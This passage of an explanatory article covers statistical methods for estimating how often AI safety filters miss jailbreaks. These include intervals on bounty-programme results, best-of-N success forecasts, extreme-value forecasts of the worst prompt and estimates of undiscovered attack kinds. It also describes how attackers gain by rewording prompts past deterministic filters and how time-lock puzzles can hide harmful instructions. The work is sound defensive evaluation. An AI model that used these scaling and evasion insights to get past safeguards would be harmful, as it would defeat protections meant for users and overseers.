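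A rating can't replace a miss rate, because it applies only to jailbreaks that someone has already found and reported. It also depends on what tools were available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone else would have received a severe rating then. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell. A fall in average ratings from one year to the next may therefore mean that the filter has improved, or only that attackers have gained better tools elsewhere.

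## Turning test counts into a rate and projecting it to more attempts

A miss rate estimated from test counts needs a margin of error, which matters most for good filters because they leave few misses to count. If a tester runs 1,500 attacks and the filter blocks every one, the estimated miss rate is zero. But a filter that misses one attack in 5,000 would also block all 1,500 about 74% of the time.

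### When the filter misses nothing

Let $p$ be the true miss rate, and suppose the $n$ attacks are independent. The chance that the filter blocks them all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. For 1,500 attacks, the limit is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so an owner who expects 100,000 attacks of the same kind can't rule out 200 misses. Lowering the limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 attacks without a miss.

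Like any miss rate, the limit holds only for the population of attacks that the tester drew from. Even when the draws are random, a tester who finds no successful attacks may have missed many. FAR.AI drew 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million and found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule of three, up to 0.3% of the combinations could still be universal, or 300,000 per 100 million.

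### Intervals for small counts

When a test produces some successes, the interval has a lower and an upper limit. The method for finding them is the same as for the one false alarm in 1,000 prompts discussed earlier. It uses the binomial distribution, which gives exact probabilities for a fixed number of attempts. When successes are rare, the Poisson distribution gives nearly the same interval with less calculation, and it also applies to rates per hour.

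Anthropic's final system had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries. If $\mu$ is the average number that testers would find in that many queries, the Poisson limits are

$$1 - e^{-\mu} = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 0.025,$$

$$e^{-\mu}(1+\mu) = 0.025 \;\Rightarrow\; \mu \approx 5.57.$$

Dividing both limits by 198 gives the interval per thousand queries. The table shows the same calculation for all four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested with bounty programmes.

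| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

All four intervals overlap, so the counts alone don't settle the order of the systems. Two systems can still differ clearly when their intervals overlap a little, so comparing them directly is a better check. If the separate classifiers and the final system were equally vulnerable, each of their 14 combined vulnerabilities would have a 695/893, or 78%, chance of being in the separate classifiers. At least 13 of the 14 would be there about 15% of the time, so luck could easily explain the difference.

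The three later systems all read the prompt and answer together, so pooling their results makes sense. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, a split at least this favourable to the later systems would happen about 4.5% of the time. This is some evidence that the new design misses fewer attacks, but the changes in questions and rewards between programmes weaken it.

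Even if testing had found no vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, the final system would not have been clearly ahead. The upper limit on its rate would have been about 0.015 per thousand queries, still above the measured rates of the single classifier and the two-stage system. Measured by time, one vulnerability in 1,736 hours is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one every 310 hours to one every 69,000 hours.

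### Attempts by the same person

These intervals treat every query as an independent trial, but a tester may send a hundred versions of one idea and learn from each refusal. Someone who has found one weakness is also more likely than other participants to find another. A million queries from ten people therefore contain much less information than a million from ten thousand.

A rough correction uses the correlation $\rho$ between results within a group. If $N$ attempts come in groups of $m$, they are worth about

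$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Suppose the 1,500 blocked attacks were really 15 templates, each filled with 100 different requests. With a correlation of 0.1 they would be worth about 138 independent attacks, and the upper limit would be 2.2% instead of 0.2%. If the template alone decided whether the filter blocked a prompt, they would be worth 15, and the limit would be 18%. A test with no misses gives the tester no way to estimate $\rho$, so it has to come from other tests.

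If testers found some vulnerabilities and the records show who found each one, an analyst can compute an interval for the rate by resampling whole testers. Suppose 50 testers send 4,000 queries each and find ten vulnerabilities in total. The analyst draws 50 testers at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all of each tester's queries and vulnerabilities. After thousands of such draws, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the resulting rates. The overall rate is 0.05 per thousand queries however the ten vulnerabilities are divided among testers, but the interval runs from 0.025 to 0.08 if ten testers found one each and from 0 to 0.125 if two testers found five each.

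Resampling testers breaks down when only one has succeeded. For the final Anthropic system, the resampled count would mostly be between 0 and 3 if testers sent similar numbers of queries. The resampled interval would be misleadingly narrow, with an upper end of about 0.015 per thousand, compared with 0.028 from the Poisson calculation. Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many vulnerabilities each tester found, so outsiders can't resample the other three programmes. The Poisson intervals in the table are best treated as the minimum uncertainty.

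Another option is to count people instead of queries. In Anthropic's first bounty programme, none of an estimated 183 active participants found a universal jailbreak. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.6% on the share of similar people who would find one with a similar effort, or 160 out of 10,000.

### From 100 attempts to 10,000

An attacker may make far more attempts than any tester can run. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker generates up to $N$ versions of a prompt and needs only one to work. Hughes and colleagues found in 2024 that success rises sharply with $N$ even when the versions differ only by random changes to the text. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents SABER, a method for forecasting success at a large $N$ from a much smaller test.

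SABER starts from the fact that some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others. Let $\theta$ be the chance that one attempt at a given request succeeds. All $N$ independent attempts fail with probability $(1-\theta)^N$. Feng and colleagues assume that $\theta$ varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $A(N)$ is the share of requests that get a harmful answer within $N$ attempts, then

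$$1 - A(N) = E\big[(1-\theta)^N\big] = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)} \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and $C = \Gamma(\alpha+\beta)/\Gamma(\beta)$ doesn't depend on $N$. The share of requests still unanswered therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts. A small $\alpha$ means many requests have a tiny chance of success, so the share falls slowly.

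Suppose a tester has already measured $A(n)$ at a small number of attempts $n$. Writing the approximation once for $N$ and once for $n$, then dividing, removes $C$:

$$\frac{1-A(N)}{1-A(n)} \approx \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha} \;\Rightarrow\; A(N) \approx 1 - \big(1-A(n)\big)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Feng and colleagues call this the anchored estimator because it starts from a measured point. If 20% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the forecast for 10,000 attempts is $1 - 0.8 \times 0.01^{0.3}$, or about 80%. Every tenfold increase in attempts halves the share of requests that have not yet succeeded. The table compares this forecast with the exact beta formula and with a calculation that treats every request as equally hard.

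| Attempts per request | Anchored formula | Exact beta formula | All requests equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 53% | 89% |
| 10,000 | 80% | 76% | over 99.9% |

Ignoring the differences between requests greatly overestimates the attacker's progress. The anchored formula also slightly overestimates it here, because the formula is accurate only when $n$ is much larger than $\beta$. A success rate of only 20% after 100 attempts with $\alpha = 0.3$ requires a $\beta$ of about 91, whereas the values Feng and colleagues fitted to their data ranged from 0.44 to 16.

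The error can be large for a well-protected system. If only 1% of requests succeed within 100 attempts, and $\alpha$ is again 0.3, the anchored formula gives a forecast of 75% success within 10,000 attempts, while the exact formula gives 36%. Feng and colleagues offer a correction that replaces each number of attempts $N$ with $N + \beta + (\alpha-1)/2$. For a good filter, either this correction or the exact formula is a better choice than the uncorrected anchored formula.

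### How well SABER predicts

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests with three attack programs, two language models and two automatic graders, making 12 combinations. They ran 10,000 attempts per request to measure the true success rates. Then they drew 100 of those attempts at random, fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of successes on each request, and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points.

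A simpler method, which takes each request's share of successes in the 100 attempts as its exact chance of success, was off by 12.04 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in those attempts can never succeed. Fitting the beta distribution to all the counts at once avoids this by allowing for a small chance of success on those requests.

The average error of 1.66 points makes SABER look more accurate than it is, because half the combinations had true success rates above 97%, which left little room for error. The average error was 0.8 points for those six and 2.5 for the other six. The worst forecast was 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SABER tends to underestimate, which is more dangerous in a safety forecast than overestimating.

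The fitted $\alpha$ ranged from 0.15 to 1.44. Making ten times as many attempts would leave 71% of the unanswered requests still unanswered at the lowest value, but less than 4% at the highest. Because of such differences, the attack that looks most dangerous can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes worked less often on the first attempt than a program trained to write suffixes, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

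Small errors in $\alpha$ also matter. Feng and colleagues calculate an interval for the forecast by putting the upper and lower limits for $\alpha$ into the anchored formula. In the worked case, a standard error of 0.04 would give a range from 71% to 86% at 10,000 attempts. Errors in $\alpha$ have a much larger effect on the number of attempts needed to reach a target. The formula gives about 1 million attempts to reach 95% success if $\alpha$ is 0.3, and 6.6 million if it is 0.25. These calculations ignore errors in the starting rate and assume that the beta distribution is correct.

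### Curves that fit the same test

The beta distribution passed a statistical check in nine of the 12 combinations. In most of the others, too many requests almost always or almost never succeeded. A long forecast can still be accurate when the fit is poor in the middle of the range, because only requests with a small chance of success have yet to succeed after many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the power law from a beta distribution, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law for any distribution that behaves like a power of $\theta$ near zero.

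Plotting success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extending a straight line often fails, for reasons Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. All the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and some points are much more precise than others. The early slope may also differ from the later one. If attacks succeed quickly on most requests but slowly on a few, a short test measures a slope set by the easy requests, while later growth depends on the hard ones. Kazdan and colleagues fit a beta distribution to the counts and use more of the test attempts on the hardest requests.

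A good fit to the test counts doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that a test with $n$ attempts per task generally doesn't determine the success rate beyond $n$ attempts, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Different distributions of task difficulty can produce identical counts in the test but different success rates beyond $n$ attempts.

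If a share $q$ of tasks remains unsolved after $n$ attempts, the share unsolved after $k$ attempts lies between $q^{k/n}$ and $q$. The lower bound applies if all tasks are equally hard, and the upper bound if some are easy and the rest impossible. In the worked case, $q$ is 0.8 at 100 attempts, so the success rate at 10,000 attempts could be anywhere from 20% to almost 100%. The forecast of about 80% comes from assuming a beta distribution. Using all the counts, not just $q$, can narrow the range.

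Singh and Singh applied their method to public records of language models attempting maths and programming problems, with 10,000 attempts per problem. With only 16 attempts per problem, the share unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one case and over 2,600 in another. In a set of 127 school maths problems, the model solved one problem 13 times in 10,000 and every other problem more than 20% of the time. A forecast from a beta distribution understated the remaining failures at least 85-fold, because a smooth curve fits a single very hard problem poorly. The same error in a forecast for a filter would make attackers look more successful than they are.

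This affects how a tester should divide a limited number of attempts among requests. In a simulation with 10,000 attempts in total, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of $\alpha$ from about ten attempts on each of 1,000 requests. That division works well if the beta distribution is right. If it may be wrong, extra requests can't replace extra attempts per request, and a tester should make many more attempts on at least some requests to check the forecast.

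### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

SABER averages over requests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how dangerous the worst prompt will be in a much larger collection. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability $p$, which is the chance that one answer to it contains the harmful content. They then convert it to a score,

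$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

which rises with $p$ and spreads out very small probabilities.

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, shows that the largest values from many kinds of distribution follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. Under it, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a score falls in a straight line as the score increases. They fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test:

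$$\ln \Pr[\text{score} > \psi] = a\psi + b.$$

To forecast the worst of $n$ prompts, they set the share to $1/n$ and solve for the score, which gives $\psi_n = -(\ln n + b)/a$. Inverting the first formula converts this score back into a probability.

Suppose the line gives the worst prompt in 100 a success probability of $10^{-6}$, and the worst in 1,000 a probability of $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a factor of 1.5, and under the straight-line assumption it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase. The worst prompt in 10,000 would have a probability of $10^{-2.67}$, about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts could easily produce no harmful answers and still support these projections.

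Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a baseline that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

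The forecasts' average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the same forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The line is fitted to only ten scores, and Jones and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to which prompts are in the test.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate but is far lower than the probability that the model gives any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers per prompt and looked for a key term. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, partly because the probabilities were larger and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts.

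Besides the worst prompt, many prompts that each look safe can together pose a large risk. If 10,000 prompts each have a one in 10,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk by adding the predicted tail to the measured probabilities, and their forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

### When a filter stands in front of the model

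A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may fail on one attempt and succeed on another. A typical input filter is deterministic, so it gives the same text the same score each time. An attacker therefore gains nothing by repeating a blocked prompt until the owner changes the filter or its threshold, but rewording the prompt may move its score below the threshold.

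Suppose a filter misses 1% of the possible versions of an attack, and the model gives a harmful answer to 20% of the prompts it receives. An attacker who picks one version and sends it 1,000 times succeeds with a probability of only 1%, because the filter has a 99% chance of blocking that version every time. An attacker who writes a new version for each attempt has a 0.2% chance each time. After 1,000 independent attempts, that attacker has succeeded with probability

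$$1 - (1 - 0.01 \times 0.20)^{1000} \approx 86\%.$$

A forecast for a filtered system must therefore come from attempts that vary the prompt as the attacker would. Resampling the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts measures only how much the answers vary once a prompt has passed the filter.

A filter may also block every version of some requests that the attack program can produce. The basic SABER model can't represent this, because under a beta distribution every request eventually succeeds. Feng and colleagues describe an extension, which they don't test, in which a share $\pi$ of requests never succeeds:

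$$A(N) \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - C\,N^{-\alpha}\right).$$

If 30% of requests in the worked case were impossible and $\alpha$ for the rest were still 0.3, the forecast for 10,000 attempts would drop from 80% to about 57%. Estimating $\pi$ is difficult. A request with a success chance of one in 10,000 will produce no successes in 100 attempts 99% of the time, so a short test can hardly distinguish it from an impossible one. An owner who counts such requests as impossible will underestimate the long-run risk.

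Filters cause a similar problem for the extreme-value method. If the filter blocks a prompt, the whole system's elicitation probability for that prompt is zero, and its score is minus infinity. If the filter misses 1% of attacks, a test with 1,000 prompts leaves about ten with usable scores. The tester would need many more prompts, because the line would otherwise be fitted to all ten instead of only the highest-scoring few, and there is no reason to expect the Gumbel pattern to hold that far below the top scores.

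### The same attacks in the test and in use

SABER and the extreme-value method assume that future attacks come from the distribution the tester sampled. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are specific to the set of requests, attack program, model and grader used, and may change if any of these do. Jones and colleagues assume that test and later prompts come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt. Kazdan and colleagues exclude attempts that depend on earlier results, although a person working on a jailbreak normally uses earlier results to choose the next attempt.

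A change in attackers has the same effect. The interval for Anthropic's two-stage system, 0.003 to 0.021 per thousand queries, applies to attackers like the bounty participants. A longer programme with the same people would have narrowed the interval, but it still would not have applied to the outside experts who found universal jailbreaks.

A modest change in the mix of attacks can shift the miss rate by more than the sampling error. The filter in the earlier example blocked all 1,500 test attacks, which put the upper limit on its miss rate at 0.2%. If one future attack in 100 uses a method absent from the test, and the filter misses half of those, they alone add 0.5 percentage points to the miss rate.

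## Estimating how many kinds of attack remain undiscovered

A tester who assumes that one future attack in 100 will use a new method needs some basis for that figure. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey insects in a rain forest, because they catch the common species many times and miss many of the rare ones. They estimate how many species they missed from the number they caught only once or twice, and software testers have borrowed their formulas.

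Suppose a filter's owner has a record of 400 successful attacks and sorts them into 60 kinds, or attack families. Of these, 24 appear once, 12 appear twice, and the other 24 account for the remaining 352 attacks.

### Kinds that appear only once

The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is the number of kinds seen exactly once, $f_1$, divided by the number of attacks, $n$. Here it is 24/400, or 6%. This works because each recorded attack can be treated as if it were the next to arrive. It would look new only if no other attack on the record were of the same kind, which is true of 24 of the 400.

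The algebra is also short. If attacks are independent, a kind with probability $p$ appears exactly once among $n$ attacks with probability $np(1-p)^{n-1}$. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

$$E\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right] = \sum_i p_i (1-p_i)^{n-1} = E[U_{n-1}].$$

Each term in the sum is the probability that a kind is absent from the first $n-1$ attacks and then appears in the $n$th. The estimate is therefore right on average for a record of $n-1$ attacks, and very slightly too high for the full record of $n$.

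All 400 attacks succeeded, so the 6% is a share of future successes, not of all attacks. The owner can expect about one in every 17 successes to be of an unrecorded kind. If 1% of attacks succeed, these would make up about 0.06% of all attacks. If the owner blocked all 60 recorded kinds and attackers carried on as before, successes would fall by about 94%.

### How far off the 6% could be

Chang, Grabchak and Zhang (2025), in *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator*, compare several ways to put a margin on the estimate. (They also report that Turing had a simple justification for it, which Good later forgot.) The standard 95% interval, with $f_2$ for the number of kinds seen twice, is

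$$\frac{f_1}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{f_1 + 2f_2}}{n},$$

or 2.6% to 9.4% in the example. In simulations this interval worked well when there were many rare kinds, but it could do badly when a sample had few one-offs. If every kind on record appears at least three times, it shrinks to exactly zero. An alternative based on the Poisson distribution would still allow a missing mass of up to 0.9% after 400 attacks.

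The standard interval relies on assumptions about how common the rare kinds are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a margin that holds for any distribution, because they need it for facts that appear only once in a model's training text. If $\gamma$ is the accepted chance of being wrong, the margin is

$$\frac{1}{n} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{n}}.$$

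For 400 attacks and 95% confidence, the margin is about 26 percentage points either way, so the missing mass could be from zero to about 32%. Cutting the margin to one point would take around 257,000 attacks. Margins of this type are very conservative, and in simulations by Chang, Grabchak and Zhang, such intervals contained the true value almost every time.

Even an error margin of one percentage point is too wide for an owner who wants to know whether the missing mass is 0.1% or 0.01%, because telling them apart requires an error that is small relative to the true value. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator can guarantee this for every distribution, however large the sample.

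The proof uses pairs of populations that can produce identical records. Suppose two rare kinds together account for 0.2% of attacks, and all rarer kinds account for another 0.2%. The record contains one of the two kinds but not the other, and none of the rarer ones. The missing mass is 0.35% if the absent kind has three quarters of the pair's share, and 0.25% if it has one quarter. Any formula gives the same answer for the same record, so it must be wrong for at least one of the populations. The proof repeats this at smaller and smaller shares, so collecting more data never removes the ambiguity.

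The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but the estimate can still be useful. The errors the theorem proves unavoidable are tiny, and Mossel and Ohannessian didn't try to find the largest ones. The Good-Turing estimate becomes accurate in relative terms when there is a long tail of rare kinds, as when frequencies follow a power law. An owner would need evidence that attack families follow such a pattern before relying on that accuracy.

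### How many kinds are left

The number of undiscovered kinds is harder to estimate than their combined probability. The usual tool, called Chao1, gives a lower bound. A kind with probability $p$ is absent from the record with probability $(1-p)^n$ and appears twice with probability $\tfrac{1}{2}n(n-1)p^2(1-p)^{n-2}$. With $f_0$ for the number of unseen kinds, adding up over kinds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

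$$E[f_0] \ge \frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{E[f_1]^2}{2\,E[f_2]}.$$

The observed counts give $0.9975 \times 24^2/24$, or about 24 unseen kinds, for a total of at least 84. This is a lower bound only on average, so the estimate from a single record can be too high by chance. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which applies these methods to software testing, explains that Chao1 is close to the true number when the rarest kinds are about equally common, and too low otherwise. Another estimator in the same survey, the second-order jackknife, gives a total of 96.

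Neither figure sets an upper limit on the number of unseen kinds. If 24 unseen kinds share 6% of successes, each has 0.25% on average, but 2,400 kinds with 0.0025% each would also total 6%. That total, the missing mass, matters more for the miss rate, though people writing fixes have more use for the number of kinds.

Böhme also describes a way to forecast from the same counts, which treats all unseen kinds as equally common. With $\hat f_0$ for their estimated number, the chance that one attack belongs to a particular unseen kind is about

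$$r = \frac{f_1}{f_1 + n\hat f_0}.$$

That kind is still missing after another $m$ attacks with probability $(1-r)^m$, so those attacks should add about $\hat f_0 - \hat f_0(1-r)^m$ new kinds. In the example, $r$ is about 0.25%, and 400 more successes would add about 15 kinds and lower the missing mass to about 2.2%. Ecologists usually advise against forecasting beyond twice the original sample. The table shows why by comparing the Chao1 forecast with logarithmic growth that starts from the same 60 kinds and the same 6%. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) postulates that the list of a language model's failure modes in one application grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested this by counting the modes found in samples of different sizes.

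| Successful attacks on record | Kinds found, Chao1 forecast | Kinds found, logarithmic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 60 | 60 |
| 800 | 75 | 77 |
| 4,000 | 84 | 115 |

The forecasts nearly agree at 800 attacks, so an owner who doubled the record would still not know which curve to trust at 4,000.

### Two teams with separate lists

Some owners have lists of the kinds that testers found, but no count of how often each one appeared. With lists from two teams, they can use capture-recapture, which ecologists developed for animals they mark, release and catch again. Suppose one team finds 20 kinds, the other finds 15, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found 6 of the first team's 20 kinds, or 30%. If it found the same share of all kinds, its 15 must be 30% of the total, which is therefore 50. In general,

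$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m},$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the lengths of the lists and $m$ is the number of kinds in common. The teams have found 29 different kinds between them, so 21 remain. If they had 10 in common, the estimate would be 30, with only 5 remaining.

The estimate is sensitive to chance. If there are 50 kinds of attack and the teams work independently, both teams will usually find between 3 and 9 of the same kinds, which puts the estimate between 33 and 100.

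A greater problem is that red teams read the same papers and use the same tools. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average chances that each team finds a given kind, and let $c$ be the covariance between those chances, which is positive when both teams tend to find the same kinds. The expected number in common is $N(\bar a\bar b + c)$, so the estimate comes out at about

$$\frac{N}{1 + c/(\bar a\bar b)}.$$

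Suppose there are 50 kinds of attack, but the methods that both teams use can find only 30 of them. The first team finds 20 kinds and the second finds 15, with 10 in common, so the formula gives an estimate of 30. This leaves out the other 20 kinds, which more work with the same methods would never uncover. If the teams deliberately divide the work, their findings overlap little and the estimate comes out too high. The same biases affect comparisons of two detectors on the same live traffic.

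### Where testers have used these estimates

Böhme applied the formulas to fuzzing, in which one program feeds another many random inputs to try to make it crash. Each path through the tested program's code counts as a species. A fuzzer ran 63.6 million inputs on an image library in 12 hours without a crash, and 447 paths were taken by exactly one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore 7 in a million. An input that crashed the program would count as a new species even on a familiar path, so the estimated chance of a crash on the next input was also at most 7 in a million. This estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate, so if the fuzzer never produces large files, the estimate excludes crashes that require them.

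The example also shows how the estimate can go wrong when the tester adapts. After 12 hours the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths, which Chao1 estimated to be 77.6% of the total, implying a total of about 6,370. After a week it had found 5,392, and the estimated total had fallen to 5,408. The earlier estimate was probably much too high, even though Chao1 should give a lower bound. A likely reason is that the fuzzer changes how it generates inputs after each discovery, whereas the formula assumes fixed probabilities.

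Forecasts can also be too low. Ten minutes into the same campaign, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements. The forecast for 15 minutes was 71.7%, but the actual figure was 83.3%. A red team's discoveries could jump in a similar way when it thinks of a new trick.

A fuzzer's discoveries don't show how often users will encounter a bug. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, therefore apply the Good-Turing estimate to defects that beta testers encounter. The result, which they call an upper bound, is one only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects, the estimate after 25 encounters averaged 29.3%, compared with a true average of 27.7%, but it was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of samples. An owner who wants a safe limit still has to add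 a margin for sampling error.

Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas also warn against using public defect archives, because most defects are filed only once, however many users encountered them. If the owner in the example deleted duplicates, the record would have 60 entries, each seen once, and the estimate would be 100%. A bounty programme that pays only for new jailbreaks will produce a similar record, because participants have no reason to report known ones.

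*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) estimates a slightly different quantity, the share of future use that will involve situations with too few examples in the data. In records from wearable sensors and from 275 hospital admissions, they found that about 95% of the probability belonged to situations with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the data. In one sensor dataset, adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement to the type of activity increased the number of categories from 14 to 78, and the estimated share rose too.

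They also calculated these results from observed frequencies, which give unseen situations a probability of zero. In the example, kinds with fewer than two recorded attacks make up 6% of the record. The Good-Turing method estimates that kinds seen once will make up $2f_2/n$ of future successes, also 6%, and that kinds not seen at all will make up another 6%. A filter trained on the record would therefore have at most one example of each of the kinds behind 12% of future successes.

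No published work seems to apply these methods to jailbreaks or prompt injection. Searches of preprints found none, but a company may have used the methods internally or published results elsewhere.

### Why attack records are difficult to use

An analyst has to decide which attacks belong to the same kind, and even a few mistakes can change the results. If the analyst wrongly labels four attacks from common kinds as four new kinds, the number of one-offs rises from 24 to 28, the missing mass from 6% to 7%, and the minimum number of kinds from 84 to 97. An owner can measure this uncertainty by having two people sort the same attacks separately and calculating the estimates from both versions.

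Repeated attacks by one person cause the opposite error. If everyone who found a rare method used it twice, no method would appear only once, and the estimated missing mass would be zero. Counting each method once per tester avoids this if the testers didn't copy each other. Such clustering can affect real data even in large samples. Chang, Grabchak and Zhang randomly split the posts of two celebrities on X and used one half to estimate how many words in the other half would be new. The other half had more new words than the interval allowed. They suggest this may be because people mention some topics in only one post.

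Some testers keep their best methods secret, perhaps to sell or reuse them. If a share $h$ of successful attacks comes from kinds that never enter the record, and $U$ is the missing mass among the rest, the probability that the next success is of an unrecorded kind is

$$h + (1-h)\,U.$$

With $h$ at 10% and $U$ at 6%, the share of successes from unrecorded kinds is 15.4%. Collecting more disclosed attacks would reduce $U$ but leave $h$ unchanged. The same formula covers kinds that attackers invent after the count. If inventions account for 20% of successes a year later, the share from unrecorded kinds is 24.8%. An owner can partly check for inventions by making an estimate from the first 200 attacks and comparing it with the share of new kinds in the next 200. This check can't detect methods that stay secret throughout.

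Attackers also often look for another method when a repair blocks the first, whereas software users don't look for another bug when developers fix one. Suppose 1,000 attacks succeed each week and the owner blocks all 60 recorded kinds. If nobody changes method, about 6% of those attacks, or 60 a week, will still succeed. If every blocked attacker finds a method that still works, the number returns to 1,000, all of unrecorded kinds. The 6% is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few attacks on an unchanged filter, but a poor guide to what will happen after a repair.

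### Models that no fast filter can protect

Discovering every kind of attack wouldn't guarantee that a filter could block them all. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some language models, any filter that runs much faster than the model will fail to distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take little time to create but a long computation to open. An ordinary-looking prompt contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful instruction inside. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and then follows the instruction. A faster filter can't solve it in time, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers consider plausible but haven't proved.

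It also depends on a model that Ball and colleagues designed to find and solve the puzzles. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. They also prove a stronger result that covers slower and more powerful filters, but it requires the model to cooperate with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key.

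The theorem shows that a developer can't promise a fast, reliable filter for every possible model. It doesn't show that any model now in use has this weakness, and Ball and colleagues didn't test a deployed filter. A filter could miss 1% or 50% of the attacks on an ordinary model without contradicting the theorem, so the filter's owner still has to measure its miss rate.

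## Finding misses in live traffic

To measure a filter's miss rate on real attacks, its owner has to look for attacks among the prompts that passed, because the block rate doesn't show how many attacks got through. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran a shadow deployment of the final system that Cunningham and colleagues describe. In a shadow deployment, a new filter normally scores real traffic without deciding what users receive. This one produced the 0.05% flag rate given earlier.

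### What a block rate leaves out

Reading every flagged prompt would separate the real attacks from the false alarms, but it would reveal nothing about the attacks that passed.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove that when any program selects items from a large collection for review and reviewers label only those items, no method can put a useful limit on how many relevant ones the program left out, even with unlimited unlabelled data. To rule out $m$ or more misses among $N_0$ excluded items, reviewers must label roughly $N_0/m$ of them, multiplied by a constant that depends on the confidence they want, even if they have already labelled everything the program selected.

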